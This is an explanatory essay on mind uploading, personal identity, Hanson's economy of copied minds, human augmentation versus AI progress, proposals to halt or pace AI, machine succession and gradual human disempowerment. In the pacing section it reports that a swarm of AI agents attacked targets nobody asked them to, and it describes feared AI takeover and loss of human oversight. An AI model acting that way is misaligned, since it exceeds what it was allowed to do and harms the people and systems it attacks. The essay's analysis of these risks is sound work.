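Even a perfect emulation might behave like a person while experiencing nothing. In that case, someone who uploaded would have replaced themselves with a machine that has no inner life. Biological theories hold that only living tissue can be conscious, while functionalist theories hold that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect each other, whatever they are made of.

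Chalmers defends functionalism by imagining that surgeons replace a brain one neuron at a time. Each artificial part responds to signals exactly as the old one did, so the person behaves as before and keeps saying that they are conscious. If the finished machine has no experience, consciousness must have disappeared along the way, and there are two ways this could happen:

- It could vanish all at once when surgeons replace a single neuron. Chalmers finds it very hard to believe that so small a change could have such an effect.
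- It could fade gradually. Halfway through, the person might see only in black and white while sincerely describing bright colours. A rational person would then be badly wrong about their own experience, with nothing in their behaviour to reveal it.

He concludes that consciousness most likely stays throughout, and that a complete emulation would have it too.

The philosopher and former biologist Massimo Pigliucci, who answered Chalmers in the same 2014 book, compares consciousness to photosynthesis. A computer can simulate every chemical step by which a leaf makes sugar, but the simulation produces no sugar. Chalmers agrees that many things work this way, and that a simulated rainstorm, for example, doesn't make anything wet, but he notes that a simulated computer does compute. They disagree about whether consciousness is more like sugar or more like computing, and neither comparison settles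 the question.

The replacement argument is a stronger objection to Pigliucci than the comparisons are. Suppose the chemistry of neurons produces consciousness. If that chemistry doesn't affect what people do, they would report being conscious even without it, so their reports are not evidence of consciousness. If it does affect what they do, a part without the chemistry would not respond exactly as the neuron did, and Chalmers's surgery would be impossible. Pigliucci's best reply is to accept that the chemistry affects behavior and deny that anyone could build silicon parts that respond exactly as neurons do. Experiments could eventually test that engineering claim.

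The philosopher Susan Schneider, author of *Artificial You* (2019), also doubts that thought experiments can decide the matter. Chalmers's argument concerns perfect replacements, and she points out that the laws of nature or the limits of technology might rule them out. She proposes a "chip test", in which surgeons replace a part of the brain that supports consciousness and ask the patient whether anything is missing.

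Schneider's test asks whether patients lose any conscious experience when a chip replaces part of their brain. A reported loss would show that the chip was inadequate. The absence of one would not prove that experience was preserved, because a chip that copied a neuron's signals exactly would produce the same reports whether or not it supported consciousness. Chalmers expects that people would stop worrying once friends with partly artificial brains were behaving normally. He is probably right, but their confidence would not be evidence that those friends were still conscious.

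### Would it be the same person?

A conscious upload could still be someone other than the original person. An identical twin with exactly the same thoughts as you would not be you, and if you died, the twin's survival would be little comfort. Whether the original person survives depends on how the upload takes place and on what makes someone the same person over time.

In destructive uploading, technicians scan the brain and destroy it. In gradual uploading, they replace it piece by piece while the person is awake. In copying, they scan the brain without harming it, so the original and the upload both exist afterwards.

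| What makes someone the same person | Destructive uploading | Gradual uploading | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same living brain or body | Death | Death at some point | The person is still the original |
| Continuous memories and mental life | Survival | Survival | Both have a claim |
| Being the closest continuation of the earlier person | Survival as the upload | Survival as the upload | The person is still the original |

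The best argument against uploading is that the upload may be only a copy. Suppose a clinic copies Dave without harming him. His body, which Chalmers calls BioDave, returns to his home and friends. It seems natural to say that BioDave is Dave and that the digital copy, DigiDave, is not. If so, it is hard to see why destroying BioDave should turn DigiDave into Dave.

The best argument for uploading is based on gradual replacement. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. It seems natural that he survives the first month, and each later month changes no more than the first did. If he survives all 100 months, he should also survive the same procedure over hours, then minutes, then seconds, and the limit of that series is destructive uploading all at once.

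At least one of these arguments must fail. A defender of uploading can reply, following the British philosopher Derek Parfit, that Dave splits in two. He cannot be identical to both BioDave and DigiDave, because they are different from each other, but he survives as both. Parfit held that this kind of survival is what people should care about. A critic can reply that Dave survives gradual uploading because the steps are gradual. If shipwrights replace a ship's planks one by one, it is natural to call it the same ship, but a duplicate built from scratch is a new one.

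Pigliucci regards destructive uploading as an elaborate way of killing oneself. Schneider disputes the idea behind much of the enthusiasm for uploading, that a person is a pattern of information. She argues that a person cannot be several people, although a pattern can exist in many places at once. She adds that ordinary objects follow a continuous path through space. If a technician sent the file of someone's brain to three computers at once, no single path would lead from the original brain to one new person.

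Her objection is persuasive against the claim that an upload is strictly identical to the original. It is weaker against Parfit, who says that survival does not require strict identity. It is also weaker against gradual uploading if the new parts stay inside the skull, because nothing then jumps from place to place.

Chalmers leans towards thinking that destructive uploading preserves the person, but he would hesitate to try it and is reasonably confident only about gradual uploading. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, by contrast, about 54% accepted or leaned towards the view that uploading is death, and about 27% the view that it is survival. A 2009 survey asked about a teleporter that rebuilds people from new matter. Among respondents who explained identity by psychological continuity, 67% chose survival and 22% chose death. Among those who explained it biologically,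 70% chose death and 12% chose survival.

Uploading a mind by scanning the brain is riskier than gradually replacing its neurons, but more feasible. Every method that can trace a whole brain's wiring destroys the brain. To replace a human brain over 100 months, surgeons or tiny robots would have to replace about 330 neurons a second without disturbing the rest, and nobody knows how to replace even one.

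### An economy of copied minds

Robin Hanson asks what would happen to the economy if uploads could work, mostly setting aside whether they would be conscious or the same people as the originals. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he assumes that emulations, which he calls "ems", will arrive before ordinary AI can do most jobs, probably within a century or so.

An employer can copy any em that can do a job. Suppose a human engineer earns $60 an hour and the computer that runs an equally good em costs $5 an hour. Employers would keep making copies until competition pushed the wage down to about $5. No human could live on that, so people would lose nearly all their jobs. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of the thousand or so most productive people, because employers have no reason to copy anyone less productive.

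Hanson pictures typical ems thinking about a thousand times faster than people, in an economy that doubles every month or so. A month would feel like 83 years to an em, so growth that looked explosive to humans would seem slow to the ems producing it. People who owned shares or land could become very rich, since the economy would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, but those with only their labour to sell would depend on savings, charity or the state. Hanson thinks the whole era might last only a year or two before something else replaced it.

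His scenario does not require minds better than human ones. Copying alone would supply the growing research workforce that the equations of self-improvement require, although these workers would still need chips, energy and experiments. The economics also seems sound if emulation arrives first, because a worker whom anyone can copy cheaply is no longer scarce. Governments could change the outcome by limiting copies or giving ems a right to higher pay, but a country that did so would face competition from those that did not.

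The assumption about timing is much weaker. In 2026 AI systems write most of the code at one leading laboratory, while nobody has faithfully emulated a worm. Unless AI progress stalls for decades, machines not copied from any particular brain will probably take over most office work before the first human emulation runs. Hanson's reasoning about wages would still apply to these machines, but the $5 would not be paid to a copied person.

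### Whether these questions can wait

Thorstad, who doubts that a singularity is likely, concludes that philosophers need not hurry to answer questions about uploading. People would feel pressure to upload mainly if machines were about to outpace them. If progress is slow, later generations can take up these questions with better neuroscience and perhaps real cases to study.

Thorstad's advice seems right for nearly everyone, and the state of brain mapping supports it whether or not he is right about AI. But a fast enough intelligence explosion might produce the scanning technology in a few years, so his advice depends more on the AI forecast than on neuroscience.

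Some companies already freeze people's brains after death, in the hope that someone will later revive or upload them. Chalmers points out that people who sign up cannot put off deciding which procedure they would want, and they can leave instructions. The choice depends on whether they think an upload would be them. It also depends on whether frozen brains keep the information an emulation would need, which nobody yet knows.

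## Whether people keep pace or are superseded

Uploading interests Chalmers mainly as a way for people to keep a place in a world that contains machines more intelligent than they are. Chalmers thinks such a world would leave people with four possibilities:

- **Extinction.** People die out.
- **Isolation.** People survive but have little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one group lives in a virtual world.
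- **Inferiority.** People and machines share a world in which people are the lesser party.
- **Integration.** People become superintelligent themselves, by enhancing their brains or by uploading and then enhancing the upload.

Chalmers favors integrating with the machines mostly because he finds the other options worse. Extinction is bad for people. Isolation would cut them off from progress elsewhere, like a culture that closes its borders to new technology. Living as the machines' inferiors may be unworkable because the machines would almost certainly run enormously faster than people, and it threatens to make human lives less significant. He grants that inferiority would be more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above everything else, but he would still much rather be their peer.

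Chalmers's worry about significance seems overstated, since people still enjoy chess even though programs beat every human player. The better argument against inferiority is that the weaker party depends on the stronger one's goodwill. Chalmers points out that the machines would not have to be hostile. If they valued scientific progress and were neutral about human existence, he would not expect people to survive in the long run.

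Integration might be open only to some people, leaving everyone else inferior to both machines and enhanced humans. In the best future Vinge could imagine, people became their own successors, and those who stayed unaltered could hope for "benign treatment". He also doubted that integration would preserve the people who chose it. A mind that lives for thousands of years has to keep growing or it will start to repeat itself, and once it has grown enough, it may feel little kinship with the person it used to be.

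### How long each round takes

To become and remain the peers of machines, people would have to improve about as fast as machines do. A long training run for a new AI model takes about three months. Neuralink, founded in 2016, still had no approval for general use of its brain implant at the end of 2026, so its first round of development has already lasted ten years. A child born from an embryo selected today will need about 25 years to grow up and learn a profession.

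| Method | Length of one round | Rounds completed in 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new AI model | about 3 months | about 100 |
| Bringing a brain implant into general use | 10 years or more | 2 at most |
| Raising a generation of selected children | about 25 years | 1 |

The size of each gain matters too, but a hundredfold difference in the number of rounds is hard to overcome. Nucleus, an embryo-screening company, claims that choosing the best of ten embryos adds about seven IQ points. An AI system that gained only a tenth of a point per round would gain ten points over 100 rounds in the same 25 years. IQ is a poor scale for machines, so this comparison only illustrates the arithmetic.

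AI could shorten some rounds of human enhancement, perhaps by helping engineers design implants or geneticists find the variants that affect intelligence. It can't make a child grow up faster, and it can only partly speed up a trial that has to follow patients for years to detect late side effects. Even iterated embryo selection, which would fit several generations into a laboratory, would produce a baby who still has to grow up.

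Using AI tools is a form of augmentation that keeps pace with AI, because it improves as the models do. The people in METR's pilot study worked nearly twice as fast with a newer model, without any change to their brains. But the person's own ability stays the same while the tool improves, and the gain lasts only as long as the person still adds something to what the tool could do alone.

Lawmaking is also slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree.

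### Three courses of AI progress

In the first scenario, **AI progress fizzles** because returns to research are too low or some bottleneck persists. In the version Vinge described in 1993, hardware stops improving because nobody can automate the design work, and people are left with very powerful machines that never "wake up". He thought this would probably look like a golden age and would also be the end of progress.

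Teams of people and machines would then last, since each would keep doing what the other does badly. Augmentation would have time to matter, and even seven points per generation would add up. Much depends on where progress stops, though, because AI systems that level off after learning most office work would still have displaced the people who did it.

Now suppose that **AI speeds up over decades**, slowed by chip shortages and the tasks that still need humans, and that machines can do most mental work by about 2050. Human-machine teams would last for years in each field, but their members would have to change roles repeatedly. A child selected as an embryo in 2027 would begin a career around 2052, just after machines had taken over most of that work. Selected children and implant users might be better at understanding and governing the machines, but they would not match the machines' abilities.

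If AI speeds up within a year or two, human augmentation would come too late. Chan and colleagues project that AI progress could become ten times as fast within about 17 months of full automation. A child conceived on the day full automation began would then be about eight months old. In their summary for GovAI, they warn that people might have little or no oversight of automated research, and that the risks could arrive much faster than society can adapt. Teaming would end first in AI research and last longer wherever physical work, law or custom slowed the machines down.

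Integration could still happen after a fast explosion, because superintelligent machines might invent the technology for it. People would then join the machines only if the machines, or whoever controlled them, were willing. Chalmers mentions that designers might build AI systems that value human enhancement.

| Course of AI progress | Teaming | Augmentation | Supersession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fizzles | Lasts | Has time to matter, though the gains are modest | Limited to the jobs machines have already learned |
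| Speeds up over decades | Lasts for years in each field, with changing roles | One generation of selected children and perhaps two of implants | Gradual, job by job |
| Speeds up within a year or two | Ends first in AI research | Too late, unless machines supply it | Rapid, and its effects depend on the machines' goals and owners |

Measurements from 2026 do not settle whether people will keep pace with machines or be superseded. AI has sped up research at the leading companies, but probably not yet by enough to sustain the acceleration. Most proposals for keeping people in charge therefore try either to speed people up or to slow machines down.

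### Speeding people up

Vinge thought it would be easier to amplify human intelligence, where evolution had already solved the hardest problems, than to work out what people are and then build machines with the same abilities. In 1993 he suggested that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He also proposed entering human-computer teams in chess tournaments.

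Vernor Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would also be a safer path than building superhuman machines, but he could not be sure of that. He wrote that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and that a mind built from scratch might be kinder because millions of years of evolution have made humans treat competition as deadly.

The history of AI is the best objection to Vinge's claim that augmenting people would be easier than building AI. Machine learning produced capable systems without anyone first working out what people are, which Vinge expected to be the hardest step. Implant makers cannot skip that step so easily, because they have to connect their devices to a brain that nobody fully understands.

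Chalmers is more hopeful than Vinge about the safety of enhanced or emulated humans. He thinks they would probably share our basic values, including faults that we understand well, so he recommends creating human-based AI first "if possible". He doubts that it will be possible, because other methods may well produce AI sooner and he considers it unrealistic to deter all other AI research. He and Vinge weigh the same evidence differently. People know a great deal about how powerful humans behave, much of it alarming, but almost nothing about how a superhuman machine would behave.

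Kurzweil expects people and machines to merge, so neither has to overtake the other. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* he predicts that in the 2030s, tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels will connect the cortex to computers in the cloud, and that by 2045 this will have expanded human intelligence about a millionfold. Computers have moved from separate rooms to desks to pockets, and he argues that this trend will continue into the body while computing power keeps growing exponentially.

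Nobody has built such robots, and the implants of 2026 let users type at about 40 words a minute. A deeper objection is that, even if Kurzweil's timetable were right, the original brain would supply only about a millionth of the capacity of a mind a million times as capable. If it also worked far more slowly than the rest, there would be little benefit in having the machine part wait for it. Kurzweil can reply that the larger mind would still be the same person, as long as it grew out of that person step by step. This is the argument for gradual uploading again, and it concerns identity rather than what the biological brain would contribute.

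Elon Musk gave a defensive version of the argument in 2016, when he warned that people might become something like house cats to much more intelligent machines. He proposed adding an electronic layer to the brain, and he co-founded Neuralink that year. In a 2017 blog post called *The Merge*, Sam Altman guessed that humanity would either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away, or work out how to merge with it successfully. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. Altman later co-founded Merge Labs, which hopes to connect with brain cells through ultrasound and specially designed molecules instead of implanted electrodes. It raised about $250 million in January 2026 from investors including OpenAI.

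Musk and Altman also run companies that build the machines they want people to keep up with. Their companies, xAI and OpenAI, release new models every few months, much faster than implants improve. A merger that lets people keep pace needs either a much slower AI industry or an implant that improves thinking. The more modest merger that Altman also had in mind, in which phones and software already shape what people think and do, has begun, but it doesn't make people better at judging what a superhuman system is doing.

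### Halting AI while people catch up

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people would lose control of superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). They want governments to halt its development, and they think raising human intelligence is the most promising way to use the time. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), a blog post in favour of raising human intelligence, says Yudkowsky mainly hopes that much smarter people could solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend.

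One worry is that enhanced people might be as dangerous as machines. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the book's website, responds that augmented humans would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. It also describes success as very uncertain and recommends that humanity explore several other paths that do not rely on AI.

*HIA and X-risk part 1* defends enhancement with a "reversal test", an argument form that Bostrom helped to develop. The paper argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk of human extinction, and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the safest one. It concludes that raising intelligence would probably reduce the risk.

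The first step is doubtful for AI. If people were not intelligent enough to design advanced chips, they would not be in danger from superhuman machines, so lower intelligence might well reduce this particular risk, though it would make much else worse. Smarter people might also build dangerous AI sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the halt would prevent this, but then their case for enhancement depends on the halt holding.

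A ban on training runs would have to hold for about 25 years, until children selected now were old enough to do research. Computing would become cheaper in that time. If its price halved every two and a half years, a training run would end up costing about a thousandth as much, and far more groups could afford to break the ban. Governments could also restrict chip manufacture, but they would then have to enforce both restrictions for a generation.

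Enhancing adults would be quicker than enhancing embryos. In *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, an online discussion, a commenter whose company works on gene editing said they wrote about enhancing adults because they thought there would probably not be enough time. The company has made progress on making many edits at once, which both adults and embryos would need. Even so, the commenter thinks smart people working on alignment now are most likely to solve it.

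Not everyone accepts that losing control is the default. Kraus (2025), reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the legal website Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, considers the case much less settled than the book's title suggests. Vinge objected to halts in general in 1993. He thought every advance in automation brings such a strong economic or military advantage that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, the time gained by a halt is valuable whether or not people use it for enhancement.

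### Pacing development

Dario Amodei (2026) made a milder proposal in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

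His first reason is less certain than he suggests. METR's review supports it for well-defined tasks at his own company, but Epoch AI's general index had risen at close to its usual pace. His second reason does not depend on acceleration.

Amodei proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states. He thought that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, but that today's models are good enough to learn from. He believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

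An extra year or two would help alignment researchers and lawmakers but would hardly affect human augmentation, which needs decades. Pacing is meant to keep people in charge of machines that are becoming more capable than they are. If it works, people may end up in what Chalmers calls inferiority, but with control over the machines' goals.

In November 2026, Amodei followed up with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines possible legislation. Its most specific idea is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day waiting period and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says*.

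A waiting period sets a minimum length for each round of self-improvement, and Ord's mathematics shows that any such minimum rules out singular growth. The length still matters a great deal in practice, because a 90-day wait allows about four rounds a year and a 14-day wait allows 26. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) estimated the effects with a model developed by his group, the AI Futures Project. If the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively, and the six-week pause in training by only two or three days. These are medians of very wide ranges. The delays are presumably short because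 a company can keep using its older models while it waits.

Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to persuade China that the United States is serious. He also wants governments to negotiate an international agreement. If that failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI's benefits would be great, and that it can be made safe.

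His critics object most strongly to the last of these reasons. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a blog post that welcomes several of his proposals, objects that he does not explain why he believes AI can be built safely or how Anthropic would notice if it could not. Some politicians want to go further than a pause. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that US congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

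Amodei's position is also commercially convenient, since Anthropic can keep selling its models while it slows down a little. The delays he has accepted are small, but they are still a cost to a company whose rivals have not matched them. They also test whether outsiders can verify a slowdown, which any stricter agreement would require.

### Machines as successors

Some people would not consider it a tragedy if machines superseded us. Hans Moravec, the roboticist who worked out how fast Solomonoff's machines would have to improve, called intelligent machines our "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name, and parents do not usually regard it as a defeat when their children surpass them. He thought people should give these descendants every advantage and bow out once people could no longer contribute.

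Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist and a founder of reinforcement learning, has argued that power will inevitably pass to either AI or augmented humans, and that people should welcome this. He reasons that nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, so no authority can decide how the world should be run. He also expects that researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

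The first step is the weakest, because governments have restricted nuclear and biological weapons without a world government, although they disagree about most things. Even if all four steps were right, they would show only that succession will happen, not that it would be good. People resist plenty of things they expect to happen eventually, such as death.

Chalmers gives the best case for the value judgement. Replacing humans would be bad from the human point of view, but it might be good from a neutral one if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. This argument requires the machines' lives to matter, and nobody knows whether the machines would be conscious. If they were not, nobody would be there to enjoy their civilisation, however complex it was. Intelligence also does not guarantee worthwhile goals. Chalmers leans towards David Hume's view that a perfectly rational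 being can want anything at all. Moravec's comparison with children assumes that our successors will resemble us in the ways we care about, but alignment researchers have not solved the problem of ensuring this.

People alive now have also not agreed to be replaced, and parents who are proud of a gifted child do not usually have to die for the child's benefit.

### Losing influence without an explosion

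People could lose control of their societies even if no machine rebelled and AI never improved suddenly. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well. People influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also because these systems need people to function. A government funded by taxes on wages needs workers who are healthy, educated and reasonably content, and a company needs customers with money to spend.

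AI could weaken people's economic and political influence. US workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy. If AI systems did the work, workers would receive a smaller share of income, so less of the spending would reflect what they want. Strikes would have no force if employers could replace the strikers with software. A state that could tax AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

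Companies would keep handing decisions to AI because those that insisted on close human oversight would fall behind. Workers would also invest less in skills they expected machines to learn, which would make the machines more necessary. Problems in one area would make problems in another harder to correct. Citizens might ask the state to protect their jobs, for example, while companies used their growing wealth to lobby against it. Each AI system could do exactly what its owner asked throughout this process, so Kulveit and colleagues think aligning individual systems would not be enough.

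Human disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people would stay well off but control a shrinking share of the economy. If human consumption doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, its share of the economy would fall from 70% to 1.4%. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer afford necessities, because AI-run businesses would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

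*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. A serious slump, a war or a political backlash could halt that progress halfway. Another objection is that machines own nothing and their profits go to human shareholders, so an economy run by AI might still serve human wishes, although those of far fewer people. Kulveit and colleagues reply that some AI systems may effectively own themselves, and that AI systems' work may be too fast and complex for their owners to oversee. For most people, it might make little difference whether they lost their influence to machines or to a few thousand shareholders.

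Countries that depend on oil revenue give some idea of what happens when states do not rely on their citizens' labour. Many are autocracies, but Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, has remained one and shares the proceeds widely. This suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive the change, though even Norway still needs its people to run the country.

### Whether comparative advantage protects wages

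Some economists doubt that AI would make human labour worthless, even if machines became better at every task. The economics writer Noah Smith made this case in 2024 using comparative advantage, the principle that someone can gain from trade even if their partner does everything better, because the partner's time is limited.

People have work at decent pay as long as AI chips are scarce enough to be worth more in other work. Suppose an hour on a chip is worth $200 when it does engineering and $30 when it does bookkeeping. A company that moved the chip from engineering to bookkeeping would lose $170 an hour, so it will hire a person to keep the books for up to $30 an hour, even if the chip would do it better.

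If chips become so plentiful that the company has all the engineering it wants, and another hour on a chip costs $2, nobody will pay a human bookkeeper more than about $2 an hour for the same work. The person still has a comparative advantage in bookkeeping, but that implies only that some trade will benefit both sides, not that the wage will be enough to live on. Wages fall for the same reason in Hanson's economy of copied minds.

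Smith's argument is therefore strongest while computing power stays scarce compared with the work available for it. AI computing power has been growing quickly, but so has demand for it. In a 2024 model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages can keep rising indefinitely if there are always enough harder tasks that machines have not yet learned. If human abilities have a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. They can start falling before then if automation outpaces investment in the buildings and equipment that people work with. Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, argued in 2025 that wages could fall below what people need to survive, because artificial workers would multiply much faster than the land and equipment that all workers need.

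Land and energy are also the weak point in Smith's argument, as he recognised. A steady wage of $30 an hour does not help much if data centres bid up the price of electricity and the cost of farmland rises with it. He suggested that governments could reserve some of these resources for people. Some human work, such as live music or childcare, might also keep its price because customers want a person to do it, although people with little income could not pay much for it.

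Pessimists worry that people will go the way of the horse. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses were as strong as before, but once tractors and trucks could do their work, most could no longer earn the cost of their feed. Unlike horses, people can own machines and vote to tax them, so the effect of collapsing wages would depend on how widely people owned the machines and whether governments still answered to voters. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would lose this political influence as their wages fell, which is a reason to settle who will own the machines while most people can still withhold their labor.
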